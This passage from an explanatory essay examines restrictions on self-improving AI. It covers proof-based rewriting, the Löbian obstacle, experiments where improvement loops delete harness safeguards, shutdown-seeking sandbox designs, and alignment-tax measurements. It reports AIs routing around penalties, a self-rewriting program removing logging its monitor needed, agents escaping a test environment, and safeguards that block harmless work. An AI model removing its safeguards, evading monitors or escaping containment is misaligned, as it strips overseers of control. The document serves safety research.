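The penalty for going online may contain such a mistake. If it covers only the AI's own connections, the AI could write a separate program that goes online and brings back the data. It would then cure 15 diseases without incurring the penalty. AI safety researchers call this kind of solution the "nearest unblocked strategy".

We can generally expect such solutions because the options most similar to a forbidden one usually share the features that gave it a high score, and often the features that made it dangerous. Suppose a dangerous plan scores 100, a thousand slight variations on it score 99, and the best harmless plan scores 60. If designers forbid only the first plan, the system will choose one of the variations. They would have to forbid all 1,001 plans before it chose the harmless one. A weak system might not find any variations, so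 the rule could pass every test and then fail once the system became better at searching.

Rewording the rule does not always help. Conitzer points out that an AI whose goal is to press its off button might find a way to press it without shutting down, while an AI whose goal is to shut down might do so in a terrible way, such as by blowing up the world. He suggests making the goal to press the button and thereby shut down, which deals with both cases but may leave others that nobody has thought of.

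The argument is weaker against restrictions that cover a whole class of options. A sealed room that stops every signal also stops slight variations on a forbidden signal. Designers can also list only what the system may do, which forbids everything they failed to think of, including good options. The argument also applies only if the system would gain something from the forbidden option. A system that disliked the forbidden outcome as much as its designers did would have no reason to search for another way to bring it about.

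### The Gödel machine

A system that aims to preserve its goal also needs a way to identify which rewrites preserve it. The Gödel machine addresses this by requiring a proof before every rewrite. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes an initial program with two parts. One interacts with the world and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The other searches for proofs, starting from axioms that describe the hardware, the initial program, the resources each computation uses, whatever is known about the environment, and the utility function the machine should maximise.

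The searcher generates possible rewrites, each paired with a proof. It stops when it proves that making the rewrite immediately will give higher expected utility than leaving the program as it is. The machine then makes the rewrite, which may replace any part of the program.

This rule takes into account better rewrites that the machine could find later. Suppose a rewrite would raise the machine's expected reward from 100 to 110, but another hour of searching would turn up one worth 120. Leaving the program as it is includes continuing the search, so that option is already worth close to 120. The machine cannot prove that the first rewrite is better, so it keeps searching. Schmidhuber concludes that each rewrite the machine makes is the best available, given its axioms and resources.

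However, the machine protects only its utility function. It will delete any safety rule that is in its code but not in its utility function as soon as it can prove that doing so increases utility. It could also remove the requirement for proof. *2006* (2007), an article on the history and future of AI, says that designers can make every rewrite optimal, "even those rewrites that destroy the proof searcher". The machine would have to prove that such a rewrite was useful, but its later changes might not need a proof.

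Schmidhuber accepts that in some environments the machine may never prove that any rewrite is an improvement. He thinks this should not worry us, because people cannot do much either when no proof exists. But people often adopt useful changes based on tests rather than proofs, so a system that waited for proofs might fall far behind one that did not.

### The Löbian obstacle

A system that relies on proofs faces a more specific problem when it designs a successor that also relies on them. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied agents that approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals. They called this "tiling" because the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. The simplest way to build such agents fails because of a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955.

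Let T be a system of axioms and rules that can express ordinary arithmetic, and let φ be any statement. Löb's theorem says that if T proves "if T proves φ, then φ is true", then T also proves φ. In outline, the argument goes as follows:

1. Suppose T proves "if T proves φ, then φ".
2. Construct a statement ψ that means "if T proves ψ, then φ". This is possible for much the same reason that a program can use its own text.
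3. If T proves ψ, it can also check that proof, so it proves "T proves ψ". Together with the meaning of ψ, this gives a proof of φ. T can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves "if T proves ψ, then T proves φ".
4. From steps 1 and 3, T proves "if T proves ψ, then φ".
5. That statement is ψ, so T has now proved ψ.
6. T can check this proof too, so it proves "T proves ψ". By step 4, it then proves φ.

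*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) explains that a proof system can prove that its own proof of a statement would be reliable only if it can already prove the statement. For example, a consistent system cannot prove "0 = 1", so it cannot prove that its own proof of "0 = 1" would be reliable.

#### Why each generation has to be weaker

Suppose an AI called Parent takes an action only if T proves that the action is safe. Parent has designed Child, which thinks faster but uses T and follows the same rule. Before building Child, Parent has to prove that everything Child does will be safe.

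Parent can read Child's code and prove that Child will act only if T proves the action safe. Parent must still infer "this action is safe" from "T proves that this action is safe". By Löb's theorem, T can prove that implication only for actions that it can already prove safe. Parent would therefore have to work out Child's actions in advance and check each one, which defeats the purpose of building a Child that can think of things Parent cannot.

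A parent agent can approve a successor that uses a weaker formal system than its own. Let T₀ be a basic system, and let T₁ be T₀ plus the axiom that everything T₀ proves is true. T₂ adds the same axiom about T₁, and T₃ adds it about T₂. An agent that uses T₃ can approve a successor that uses T₂, which can approve one that uses T₁, which can approve one that uses T₀. The agent that uses T₀ cannot approve a successor of this kind. Starting with T₁₀₀ would allow a hundred generations of successors instead of three, but the process would still end.

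In this case a safety rule blocks improvement even if every possible successor would be safe, because the parent system cannot approve even a close copy of itself. The limits on external gates, by contrast, arise because some unusual program has a safety property that nobody can prove. According to *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), the agent cannot even affirm that its reasoning before the modification was sound.

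The obstacle remains for reasoners with limited memory and speed, because a version of Löb's theorem also holds for them. A Gödel machine would have the same difficulty whenever the value of a rewrite depended on proofs that the new version would find later. It could still approve a rewrite that provably gave the same answers in half the time, because proving this would not require trusting any future proofs.

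### Ways round the obstacle

One solution is to stop the system from rewriting the part that approves its actions. *Paradoxes of rational agency* suggests letting a successor think but not act. For example, Child could propose each action with a proof, and a checker kept unchanged from Parent would verify the proof before allowing the action. Parent would not have to trust Child's judgement. The designers would have to trust T, but they would not need a proof within T that T is reliable.

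This is close to the original idea of a safety seed, and it leaves Child free to find better plans and better ways of proving them safe. But the system could never adopt a stronger set of axioms, and the checker would have to keep up with Child. Like any gate, the checker would also need protection.

Another approach is to change the logic. *Paradoxes of rational agency* also uses a notion of "assertibility" to construct formal systems that can affirm their own soundness. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) looks at standard logics of knowledge and belief and shows that many become inconsistent when an agent can form statements about its own beliefs. Löb's theorem follows from three conditions:

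- If the agent believes A and believes that A implies B, it believes B.
- If it believes A, it believes that it believes A.
- It believes everything that the logic proves.

A logic that allows such self-referring statements can therefore avoid the theorem only by weakening at least one of these conditions. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* presents two logics that avoid the theorem and remain a defensible model of human-like knowledge and belief. Even if the weaker logic is consistent, Parent would still have to prove enough about Child's actions within it to approve Child.

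#### Replacing proof with probability

An agent can also give up certainty. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem does not apply to probabilistic reasoning, and uses this to prove several tiling theorems for agents that follow updateless decision theory. Such an agent chooses the response it would have wanted to commit to before it knew what situation it would be in.

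In the simplest theorem, the agent chooses a complete plan for every possible situation at once. Demski and colleagues assume that the results depend only on how the agent behaves, not on how it produces that behaviour. For every plan in which the agent rewrites itself, another plan then leads to the same behaviour without a rewrite, so rewriting itself can never give the agent an advantage. But the agent never has to trust a later version of itself, because it has already chosen what to do in every situation.

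A more realistic theorem covers an agent that chooses each response separately and does not know its later choices, but the proof requires much stronger assumptions. Each rewrite can change only one response and cannot lead to further rewrites. The agent also has to know how good its best future action will be before knowing which action that is. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an undated web note, claims that if this estimate is off by at most ε, no rewrite can seem more than ε better than leaving the agent alone. The error would still have to shrink to zero as the agent learned.

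These theorems show only that the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself, so an agent that is indifferent between keeping and dropping a safeguard could still drop it. The theorems also leave out a seed AI's main reason to rewrite itself, which is to think better. The agents in them can already calculate the best action by their own beliefs, so they gain nothing from a more efficient program. Demski and colleagues acknowledge that a realistic theorem has to deal with limited computation, and say that tiling theorems are far from offering significant practical advice.

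*Formalizing the presumption of independence* discusses another substitute for proof, a "heuristic estimator" that would form estimates from arguments and revise them when given new ones. If such an estimator were told that a good argument for a conclusion existed, it might accept the conclusion without seeing the argument. Löb's theorem does not seem to prevent this kind of self-trust, but the paper presents it only as plausible and does not prove it.

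*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the Gödel machine's proof with a statistical test of each change, which is easier to put into practice. A limited risk budget keeps the probability of ever accepting a non-improvement below a level the user chooses. But like other gates that check only for improvement, the test could let the machine remove a safeguard that the chosen objective leaves out.

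### How safeguards can disappear unnoticed

AI systems that improve themselves today rely on tests rather than proofs, and at least one has already removed part of its own safety equipment. *Masked Erosion* (Liu and Long, 2026) cites the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that rewrites its own code. The program removed the logging that its detector for false statements needed.

So and colleagues studied a less obvious way for an AI agent to lose protection. Many agents consist of a fixed language model and a "harness", the prompts and rules around it. A self-improving agent edits its harness and keeps an edit if it passes a test, usually by scoring better on a batch of tasks. If two safeguards prevent the same harm, deleting one has little visible effect because the other still works. So and colleagues call such a deletion "masked". Deleting the other safeguard may then leave nothing to prevent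 the harm.

Their experiments used two simulated environments, one where the agent could misuse another person's login details and one where it could delete data that somebody still needed. Each harness began with four written safeguards, and the researchers measured how often harm occurred with every combination of them. They considered a harness protected if harm occurred in no more than 5% of tests. Its "margin" was the smallest number of safeguards whose removal would leave it unprotected.

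The researchers ran 411 improvement loops with ten different gates. In 393 of these, they proposed deleting one safeguard at each step, and the gate accepted or rejected each proposal. Most loops had eight steps and tested each proposal on 40 tasks, about four of which gave the agent a chance to cause harm.

With the main model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the harness for the login tasks started with a margin of 2. Deletions that left the harness protected caused new harm in 1.6% of tests, compared with 42.2% for deletions that left it unprotected. Checking four tasks for harm would detect a deletion that left the harness protected only about 6% of the time.

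So and colleagues tried each of these gates in six loops:

| Condition for accepting a change | Harnesses left unprotected | Average final margin | Misuse with a weaker model | Ordinary tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves more tasks | 5 of 6 | 0.33 | 48% | 36% |
| Solves more tasks, with no new harm in the batch | 1 of 6 | 0.83 | 40% | 41% |
| Solves more tasks and passes 120 extra tests for harm | 0 of 6 | 1.17 | 21% | 44% |
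| Solves more tasks and stays protected without any one safeguard | 0 of 6 | 1.33 | 4% | 37% |
| Shows a statistically significant improvement | 0 of 6 | 1.83 | 0.4% | 39% |

The simplest gate accepted 48% of proposed deletions, mostly because random variation made the new harness look slightly better. The improvements were not real, since the original harness solved 40% of ordinary tasks in the final test. A gate that required statistical significance accepted 4% of deletions.

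The 120 extra tests stopped the harness from becoming unprotected, but five of the six final harnesses would have become unprotected if they had lost one more safeguard. This mattered when the researchers put a different model into the same harness. Either of two safeguards was enough for DeepSeek, but Qwen3-30B, a weaker model, relied mainly on one of them and often misused the login details if the loop had deleted it.

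#### When a safeguard lowers the score

Requiring statistical significance worked well when the safeguards barely affected performance, but much less well when they slowed the agent down. In the second environment, an agent with only three steps per task solved 30% of ordinary tasks with all four safeguards and 100% with none. Deleting safeguards was therefore a real improvement by the gate's standard, and 7 of 12 loops ended up unprotected despite the significance test.

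Testing more carefully could make this worse. When one safeguard reduced success by 15 percentage points, all six harnesses kept it under a significance test on batches of 20 tasks. With batches of 40, all six lost it, because the larger batches made it easier to detect that removing the safeguard improved success. A restriction that reduces capability even slightly may therefore be at risk from any gate that measures capability accurately but not what the restriction protects.

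#### Freezing the rules

So and colleagues tested two remedies. One was to undo any change to the safety rules while letting the loop edit everything else. In four loops where a language model rewrote the text freely, all the final harnesses kept their original rules. They solved more ordinary tasks than the harnesses from other loops of this kind, and the weaker model caused harm in only 1.9% of tests. In the environment with a three-step limit, freezing just the most important safeguard kept all six harnesses protected but reduced the success rate by 5 percentage points.

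Freezing the text of a safety rule does not guarantee that the system's behaviour stays the same. One harness kept every safety rule but added a tip elsewhere that discouraged extra checks. In three runs of GEPA, an existing program for improving prompts, So and colleagues also found that all three final harnesses kept the rules about login details word for word, but two had new instructions that led the weaker model to misuse those details.

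The other remedy, the fourth gate in the table, removes each safeguard in turn and checks that the rest still prevent harm. It kept every harness protected in the deletion experiments, but under the three-step limit it reduced the success rate by 35 percentage points. When a language model could edit the wording freely, the gate let it weaken one of the safeguards in all three loops.

These experiments show how gates respond to deletions, but not how often a self-improving system would propose them. They also provide more evidence about moving a harness to a weaker model than about a system that becomes stronger. With two more capable models, harnesses that had lost safeguards caused harm only about 2.5 percentage points more often than those that had kept them. So and colleagues recommend preventing the optimiser from changing safety-critical behaviour, and rechecking the harness whenever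 the model changes.

### Making shutdown the goal

Freezing a rule protects it from a system that would otherwise remove it. Conitzer instead proposes removing the conflict by making shutdown the AI's primary goal. The AI would pursue a secondary goal, such as answering people's questions, as long as it could not reach the off switch. He credits earlier work by Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson, among others, with a similar idea.

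His design puts the AI inside two nested sandboxes, which limit its access to everything outside. The outer one is as strong as possible, and the inner one is deliberately weaker. The off switch lies between them. Any ability that would worry the designers should also give the AI a quick way out of the inner sandbox. For example, they could set up a public web page that shuts the AI down as soon as anyone visits it. If the AI gained unrestricted access to the internet, it could achieve its primary goal immediately. To guard against manipulation, they could add puzzles about human psychology that are easier than manipulating a real person.

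In what Conitzer calls a shutdown safety valve, the AI would try to get itself shut down. It would try to set off a tripwire that other AIs might try to avoid. This goes further than safe interruptibility, which only keeps an agent from learning to avoid interruptions.

He gives an informal proof that nobody would create a dangerous AI if four conditions held:

1. For every dangerous combination of abilities, some lower level of ability is already enough to escape the inner sandbox.
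2. Developers will test an AI between that lower level and the dangerous one before they try anything stronger.
3. That AI will immediately leave the inner sandbox and press the button.
4. Developers will then stop creating stronger AIs.

The short proof is that before creating a dangerous AI, the developers would have tested a weaker one that shut itself down, and they would then have stopped. Conitzer says these assumptions are strong, and that stating them helps show how hard it is to make the method foolproof.

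The first condition requires designers to anticipate every dangerous ability. If an AI can manipulate people but cannot solve the puzzles, the inner sandbox is too strong. The second fails if abilities increase in one large jump. The third may fail if the AI does not pursue its goals in the intended order. An AI trained earlier to complete every objective might postpone its shutdown until it had finished its other work. It might also change the world to make its shutdown more certain, or build other AIs to check that it had shut down. The fourth depends on people, who might restart the AI with a stronger inner sandbox each time it escaped.

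Conitzer also considers that the valve might work too late, with people depending on a powerful AI for years before it found a way to shut down. He therefore prefers puzzles that an AI will either solve at once or never solve. The AI might also waste time looking for an exit, though he thinks designers can ensure that giving up and doing the assigned work soon becomes its better option. He does not claim that a valve is always harmless, since it might shut down an unexpectedly powerful AI that would have been good for people.

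Omohundro's argument now favours the designers of a seed AI, because a system that tries to be shut down has a reason to give its successors the same goal. But it also has a reason to become more capable, since greater ability may help it reach the button. Conitzer warns that such an agent may gather power until it can shut itself down. His proof covers a series of AIs that people build and test one at a time, so a system that rewrote itself between tests could go from harmless to dangerous without meeting the second condition.

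If the valve worked as intended, it would also stop the system well before superintelligence. A system that greatly exceeded people in virtually all domains could almost certainly persuade someone to visit a web page. Its operators could let it become more capable only by making the exit harder to reach, and they would have to be confident that the abilities they had stopped guarding against were not dangerous.

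## How much capability do real safety measures cost?

Companies already restrict their language models, so researchers can measure what some safety measures cost. A language model first learns from a huge amount of text and then usually goes through safety training, which teaches it to refuse harmful requests. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, define the alignment tax as

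tax = score before safety training − score after safety training

on a fixed set of tests of general ability. The tax therefore depends on the tests, and it is negative if safety training raises the scores. *SAVeR²* (2026), which proposes a way to avoid the tax, counts only drops in reasoning scores, so its version cannot fall below zero. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the tax as a loss that "inevitably" follows from safety training, but whether the loss is inevitable is what the measurements should tell us.

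According to the survey, Lin and colleagues did the first comprehensive study. They found that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers that people prefer, lowered the model's scores in translation, reading comprehension and question answering. The best remedy they tried was to average the model's parameters from before and after this training, but a small drop in scores remained.

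### Safety training and reasoning

Losses can be much larger in reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before answering. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied s1.1-32B, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model that other researchers had made from a general-purpose Qwen model. The team trained it with five passes through 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals, and compared two datasets. In DirectRefusal, every refusal follows the same short piece of reasoning, while in SafeChain the reasoning is long and differs from question to question.

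They measured ability with a mathematics competition (AIME24), graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and 500 mathematics problems (MATH500). They also asked each model 1,000 new harmful questions and used another model to judge the answers.

| Model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7% |
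| s1.1-32B, after reasoning training | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B with DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8% |
| s1.1-32B with SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers but lowered average ability by 31 points, more than the 23 points that reasoning training had added. SafeChain lowered ability by only 7 points, but the model still gave harmful answers to almost a third of the questions. Huang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training.

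The table also shows that reasoning training more than tripled the rate of harmful answers. The training weakened the original model's safeguards even though nobody was trying to remove them. A safety seed would have to withstand such side effects as well as deliberate changes.

Two other reasoning models gave less regular results. SafeChain lowered DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's GPQA score by only 1 point and cut its harmful answers from 50.7% to 42.1%. LIMO-32B lost 8 points without becoming any safer, as its harmful answers rose slightly from 29.5% to 30.5%.

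Huang and colleagues suspected that SafeChain reduced the DeepSeek model's capability so little because a closely related model had written it. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this on the smaller s1.1-7B in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*. They had the model rewrite the training examples' reasoning and refusals in its own words, replaced rewrites that rambled or commented on the task with the original text, and trained the model on the result.

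Training on the original DirectRefusal data lowered the model's average score on four reasoning tests from 57.8 to 18.5, while training on the rewritten data lowered it only to 48.7. The share of safe responses rose from 38.3% before safety training to 99.5% with the original data and 96.3% with the rewritten data. Rewriting the examples prevented about three-quarters of the loss in reasoning performance and kept nearly all of the safety gain, which suggests that most of the loss came from how the examples were written and not from learning to refuse. The method recovered 21 points with a second dataset but only 3 with a third, and some loss remained in every case.

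Models that reason well can also be safe. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) compared 32 models and found that the three safest were all reasoning models. The models differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much capability any of them lost through safety training, but the finding is hard to reconcile with a general conflict between reasoning and safety.

### What sets the size of the trade-off?

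A theory of the trade-off has to explain why some safety data cost so much more than others. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, consider a model that is already safe and that somebody wants to train for a new task. To preserve its safety, the trainer mixes in safety examples and minimises

task loss + λ × safety loss

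Each loss is low if the model gives a high probability to the desired answers, and λ sets how much safety counts. Chen and colleagues measure the capability gap by how far the task loss stays above its lowest possible value. They prove that

capability gap ≤ λ × Σ (prompt's share of the safety data × disagreement)

where the sum covers only prompts that appear in both the task data and the safety data. "Disagreement" is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the answers that the safety data call for differ from the answers that the task data call for.

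Suppose λ is 0.5, a tenth of the safety data consists of prompts that also appear in the task data, and the disagreement on each is 2. The gap is then at most 0.5 × 0.1 × 2 = 0.1. If the task is bookkeeping and the safety data are all about explosives, no prompts overlap and the gap is zero. A conflict arises when one dataset contains an answer to a request such as "find the security holes in this program" and the other contains a refusal.

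Raising λ improves safety but also raises the upper bound on lost capability. Safety also depends on how closely the trainer's safety examples resemble the ones that originally made the model safe, and those original examples may not be public.

The proof compares the trained model with an ideal one that gives the task answer to every task prompt and the safety answer to every other prompt. It therefore assumes that the model is flexible enough to do both perfectly and that training finds the best solution. A real network may have to use the same parameters for both jobs, so improving one may worsen the other. This interference is a plausible cause of the alignment tax, but the proof's assumptions exclude it.

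The theorem by Chen and colleagues puts an upper limit on the loss of capability, so the loss could still be zero. The theorem therefore does not show that any trade-off is fundamental, despite the paper's title. To prove that safety must reduce capability, they would have needed a lower limit above zero.

They also analyse a strategy that keeps the model's parameters within a fixed distance of the safe version, which limits the loss of safety for the same reason as the ball in Scrivens's verifier. Their corresponding theorem about capability guarantees an improvement that does not shrink as this distance shrinks. As stated, this cannot be right for very small distances, because the parameters could hardly change, leaving little room for improvement.

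In the experiments with Llama-2-7B, the model lost the least capability when its new task was code editing, where the prompts overlapped little with the safety data. Keeping the model's parameters close to those of the safe version limited capability more than mixing in safety examples did. However, the "safety data" came from Orca, a collection of general instructions with answers written by GPT-4, so the experiments tested a conflict between two sets of ordinary answers. The results might differ for a conflict between answering and refusing.

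### Steering safety training away from general ability

If safety training damages other abilities because they share parameters, it may help to change the parameters in a different direction. At each step, ordinary safety training moves the parameters in the direction that improves safety fastest. Sun and colleagues remove the part of this movement that would also affect general ability:

1. Every few steps, calculate the directions in which changing the parameters would most quickly affect performance on small samples of general tasks.
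2. Calculate the next safety update.
3. Subtract any part of the update that lies along those directions.
4. Apply what is left.

Suppose a model has only two parameters, and only the first affects general ability. If the safety update is (3, 4), the method changes it to (0, 4). General ability stays the same, and safety improves 64% (16/25) as fast as it would with the original update. If the safety update is (5, 0), the method removes all of it, and the model learns no safety. The method therefore works only if safety can improve in some direction that doesn't affect general ability.

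Sun and colleagues tested it on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with two rounds of safety training. The model learned to imitate good answers in one round and learned from comparisons between answers in the other.

| Test | Before | After ordinary safety training | After training with projection | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 64.3 | 51.9 | 64.0 | 97% |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 3.3 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 89% |
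| Misleading wording (AdvGLUE) | 77.6 | 66.9 | 72.4 | 51% |
| Graduate science (GPQA) | 34.2 | 31.0 | 31.3 | 10% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 73.5 | 72.1 | 70.6 | None; loss doubled |
| Helpful, honest and harmless answers (HHH) | 88.8 | 88.4 | 89.0 | All |

The average score across the six tests fell from 56.9 to 51.8 with ordinary training and to 55.0 with projection, so projection recovered about 63% of the loss. Projection hardly changed safety. The score on StrongReject, which tests whether a model refuses harmful requests, was 97.1 with projection and 95.5 without it.

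On Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, projection recovered more than three-quarters of the average loss but lowered safety. The safety scores were 94.5 instead of 99.9 on StrongReject and 45.8 instead of 59.4 on WildChat.

The paper's headline figure for Qwen, an "average gain" that rises from 34.0% to 42.7%, is a poor measure of how much capability the safety measures take away. It averages the percentage changes on ten tests of safety and ability. About 7.5 points of the rise come from SimpleQA, where the model's share of correct answers went from 0.5% to 3.0%. Sun and colleagues advise readers to look at the individual scores.

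The projection protects only the abilities its designers sample. When Sun and colleagues used only examples of helpful answers in a simpler version of the training, the SimpleQA score was 1.9. Adding examples of truthful answers raised it to 3.4. Designers of a seed AI would have to sample the abilities it needs to keep improving, and it may not have some of them yet. The calculation is also accurate only for small steps, so losses of ability can build up over long training.

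### Are safe policies too rare to find?

Training methods would not help much if there were almost no safe policies to find. *The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) argues that perfectly safe policies are a tiny share of all policies. Suppose a policy reads an input of *m* bits and answers 0 or 1. There are 2ᵐ possible inputs and two possible answers to each, so there are 2^(2ᵐ) possible policies. If only one is safe, its share is one in 65,536 for 4-bit inputs and about one in 10³⁰⁸ for 10-bit inputs.

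The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't show that safe policies are impossible to find, because it applies equally to useful abilities. Of all the policies that read a 10-bit number and answer yes or no, exactly one always gives the right answer to "Is this number even?". That policy is as rare as Yao's safe one, but a programmer can write it in one line because it only needs to check the last bit.

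The share of policies that are safe also depends on the safety condition. Half are safe if the only rule is that the policy must not output 1 for one particular input, and all are safe if a physical barrier enforces the condition whatever the software does.

To support the argument, Yao simulated 50,000 random policies, all simple linear ones, and found that 0.372% had less than a 1% chance of causing harm. At that rate, picking policies at random would turn up an acceptable one after about 270 tries on average. Training should do much better because each step uses the model's errors to decide what to change. Huang and colleagues cut harmful answers from 60.4% to 0.8% with ten minutes of training on eight processors. Xie and colleagues found that ten examples were enough to make a model refuse effectively, and they suggest that safety training may mainly activate knowledge the model already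 has.

Yao writes about perfect safety, and an error rate of 0.8% is far from that. Even a model that passed all 1,000 test questions might not be perfectly safe, since a model that gives harmful answers 0.3% of the time has a 5% chance of passing them all. Yao is right that learning about a one-in-a-million disaster from experience takes on the order of a million examples, but that difficulty comes from a lack of evidence and would exist even if safe policies were common.

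#### Would training miss a thin target?

Yao also argues that safe policies form such a thin set that a training path will almost certainly miss it. The proof assumes that the set is thin and that the path is "generic", which means that it has no special relationship to the set. The path is not generic when training rewards safety, because the reward steers it towards safe policies, much as the slope of a bowl steers a marble towards the lowest point even though that point has no volume.

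The proof that safe policies have zero volume also seems to fail. Yao measures a network's safety by a margin that changes continuously with its parameters, so a region of safe networks surrounds any network whose margin is larger than required, as in Scrivens's ball verifier.

Yao claims that changes that improve capability and changes that improve safety generally point in opposite directions. If they were exactly opposite, projection would remove the entire safety update. But Qwen learned to refuse harmful requests at least as well with projection as without it, so at least part of what it needed to learn did not conflict with the abilities that Sun and colleagues protected.

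### One model with two levels of safeguards

Companies also add safeguards outside the model, which can lower its scores without changing its parameters. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 share the same parameters. Fable is available to the public and has extra safeguards that block some tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser safeguards and is available only to vetted users. Comparing their scores measures the effect of the extra safeguards, but not of the safety training that both versions share.

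paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, a blog post, reports Anthropic's results on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which has 66 tasks in areas such as physics simulation, formal proofs and computer-aided design. Mythos scored 60.9% and Fable 55.8%, a difference of three or four tasks. Each score has a standard error of about two points. If the errors are independent, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 7% of the time. The better evidence is a footnote in which Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where the safeguards intervened. An older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, took over those tasks.

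Cybersecurity is not one of the benchmark's subject areas, so the cybersecurity safeguards interfered with work they were not supposed to prevent. Anthropic says it chose a wide safety margin while it improves the classifiers that detect dangerous requests, and that the classifiers will continue to block some harmless uses. On two other benchmarks, OSWorld and AutomationBench, Fable scored zero on every task where the safeguards intervened.

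ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* reports the company's claim that its safeguards produce 60% fewer false positives than those of the previous version. Part of the reduction comes from Anthropic loosening its rules, which now let users look for software vulnerabilities as long as they do not develop ways to exploit them.

Handing suspicious requests to an older, weaker model reduces the capability available to the user, but it can also make the system less safe in one respect, because the older model may be easier to fool. According to paddo, the system card describes Fable as slightly less aligned than Mythos because the older model answers some requests that Mythos would have refused. In one test with a strong attacker, every successful attack on Fable came through the older model, and none came through the 2,826 answers that Fable gave directly.

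### A delay or a ceiling?

Fable 5, released in June, scored 42.0% on the same benchmark, almost 14 points less than Fable 5.1 scored in September. At that rate, the gap that the extra safeguards create between Fable and Mythos equals about a month of progress. If the safeguards only delay a system that keeps improving, the restricted version will eventually reach every level that the other version reaches.

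But if the safeguards always block 5% of the tasks and each blocked task scores zero, the restricted version can never score above 95%, however capable the model becomes. Today's measured gap could be the same in both cases. To tell them apart, researchers would have to measure the gap across several model generations with the same safeguards, but Anthropic changed its safeguards between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

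A ceiling of 95% would not necessarily rule out superintelligence. If the blocked tasks are scattered among many domains, the system could still greatly exceed people in each of those domains. But if the blocked tasks make up most of one important domain, such as cybersecurity, the system may not qualify as superintelligent.

These tests can't measure differences in capability beyond what their hardest problems require. The s1.1-32B model already solved 91.6% of the problems in MATH500 before safety training. If a restricted model and an unrestricted one both solved all of them, the test would show no loss of capability, even if the unrestricted model could also solve far harder problems. Oh and colleagues' simulated car tasks have the same limitation, because they gave an unrestricted agent little chance to do better.

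The capability loss behind a low score may also be reversible. A model trained on DirectRefusal may have learned to reason too briefly, which further training might correct. Other safety measures, such as removing dangerous material from the training data, could leave gaps that are harder to fill.

None of these experiments let a restricted model design its own successors. A direct test would be to restrict one of two copies of a seed AI and let both improve themselves until they stopped getting better. But the unrestricted copy might become the uncontrolled superintelligence that the restriction is supposed to prevent.

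## When in development should a restriction be built in?

Nobody can safely run that comparison, so designers have to choose when to add a restriction without knowing how much it will eventually limit the system's capabilities. They may choose the wrong restriction if they add it early, but if they wait, they may run out of time or find that it only hides what the system has already learned.

### How fast would the system improve?

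Barrett and Baum distinguish a hard takeoff, which happens too quickly for people to intervene, from a soft one, which leaves them time to act. Suppose each version of a seed AI designs a successor twice as capable. If each design takes a month, people have ten months to watch the system become about a thousand times as capable and can examine every version. If each takes an hour, the same growth could happen overnight. Barrett and Baum conclude that the design of the seed AI matters more when a hard takeoff is likely, because nobody will be able to adjust the system once the takeoff begins.

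There are two schools of thought about how to give a superintelligence safe goals. In one, designers would build safety measures into the seed AI and prove them correct before launch. This would delay the launch and could not remove every risk, since the designers might choose a bad goal or the hardware might fail. In the other, designers would launch without a proof and shape the system's goals through reward and punishment as it grows. This can work only in a soft takeoff, where the system becomes superintelligent gradually. Supporters of proofs object that the trainers might wrongly believe the system's goals would stay safe outside its training environment.

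Even a plan to add restrictions later needs an early safety measure, because the seed AI has to accept training as it becomes more capable. Barrett and Baum list this openness to training among the measures that designers would build in before takeoff.

Delaying a restriction is also different from delaying the AI's launch. Some researchers whom Barrett and Baum cite expect that a seed AI launched earlier would improve more slowly, because it would have worse hardware and programming languages. People would then have more time to correct it, but its designers would have had less time to make it safe before launch.

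### Choosing before anyone knows what to forbid

The main argument for waiting is that designers will understand the dangers better later. A rule based on experience with weak systems may miss ways a stronger one could cause harm. The agents that broke out of OpenAI's test environment in July 2026, for example, exploited weaknesses its designers had not known about. An early rule may also be too strict, because designers cannot yet tell which abilities are harmless.

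Whether to act now or wait depends on how much more likely a later restriction is to work and how likely people are to still be able to add one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a restriction chosen today has a 60% chance of working, while one chosen in two years would have a 90% chance. If there is only a 50% chance that people will still be able to add a restriction then, waiting succeeds 45% of the time, so acting now is better. Waiting is better if that chance is more than two-thirds.

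#### Rules that people can revise

The designers could also install today's restriction and replace it in two years if they still can. In the same example, this succeeds 75% of the time, as long as a faulty first restriction does no lasting damage before they replace it. A revisable restriction therefore seems to combine the advantages of acting early and waiting.

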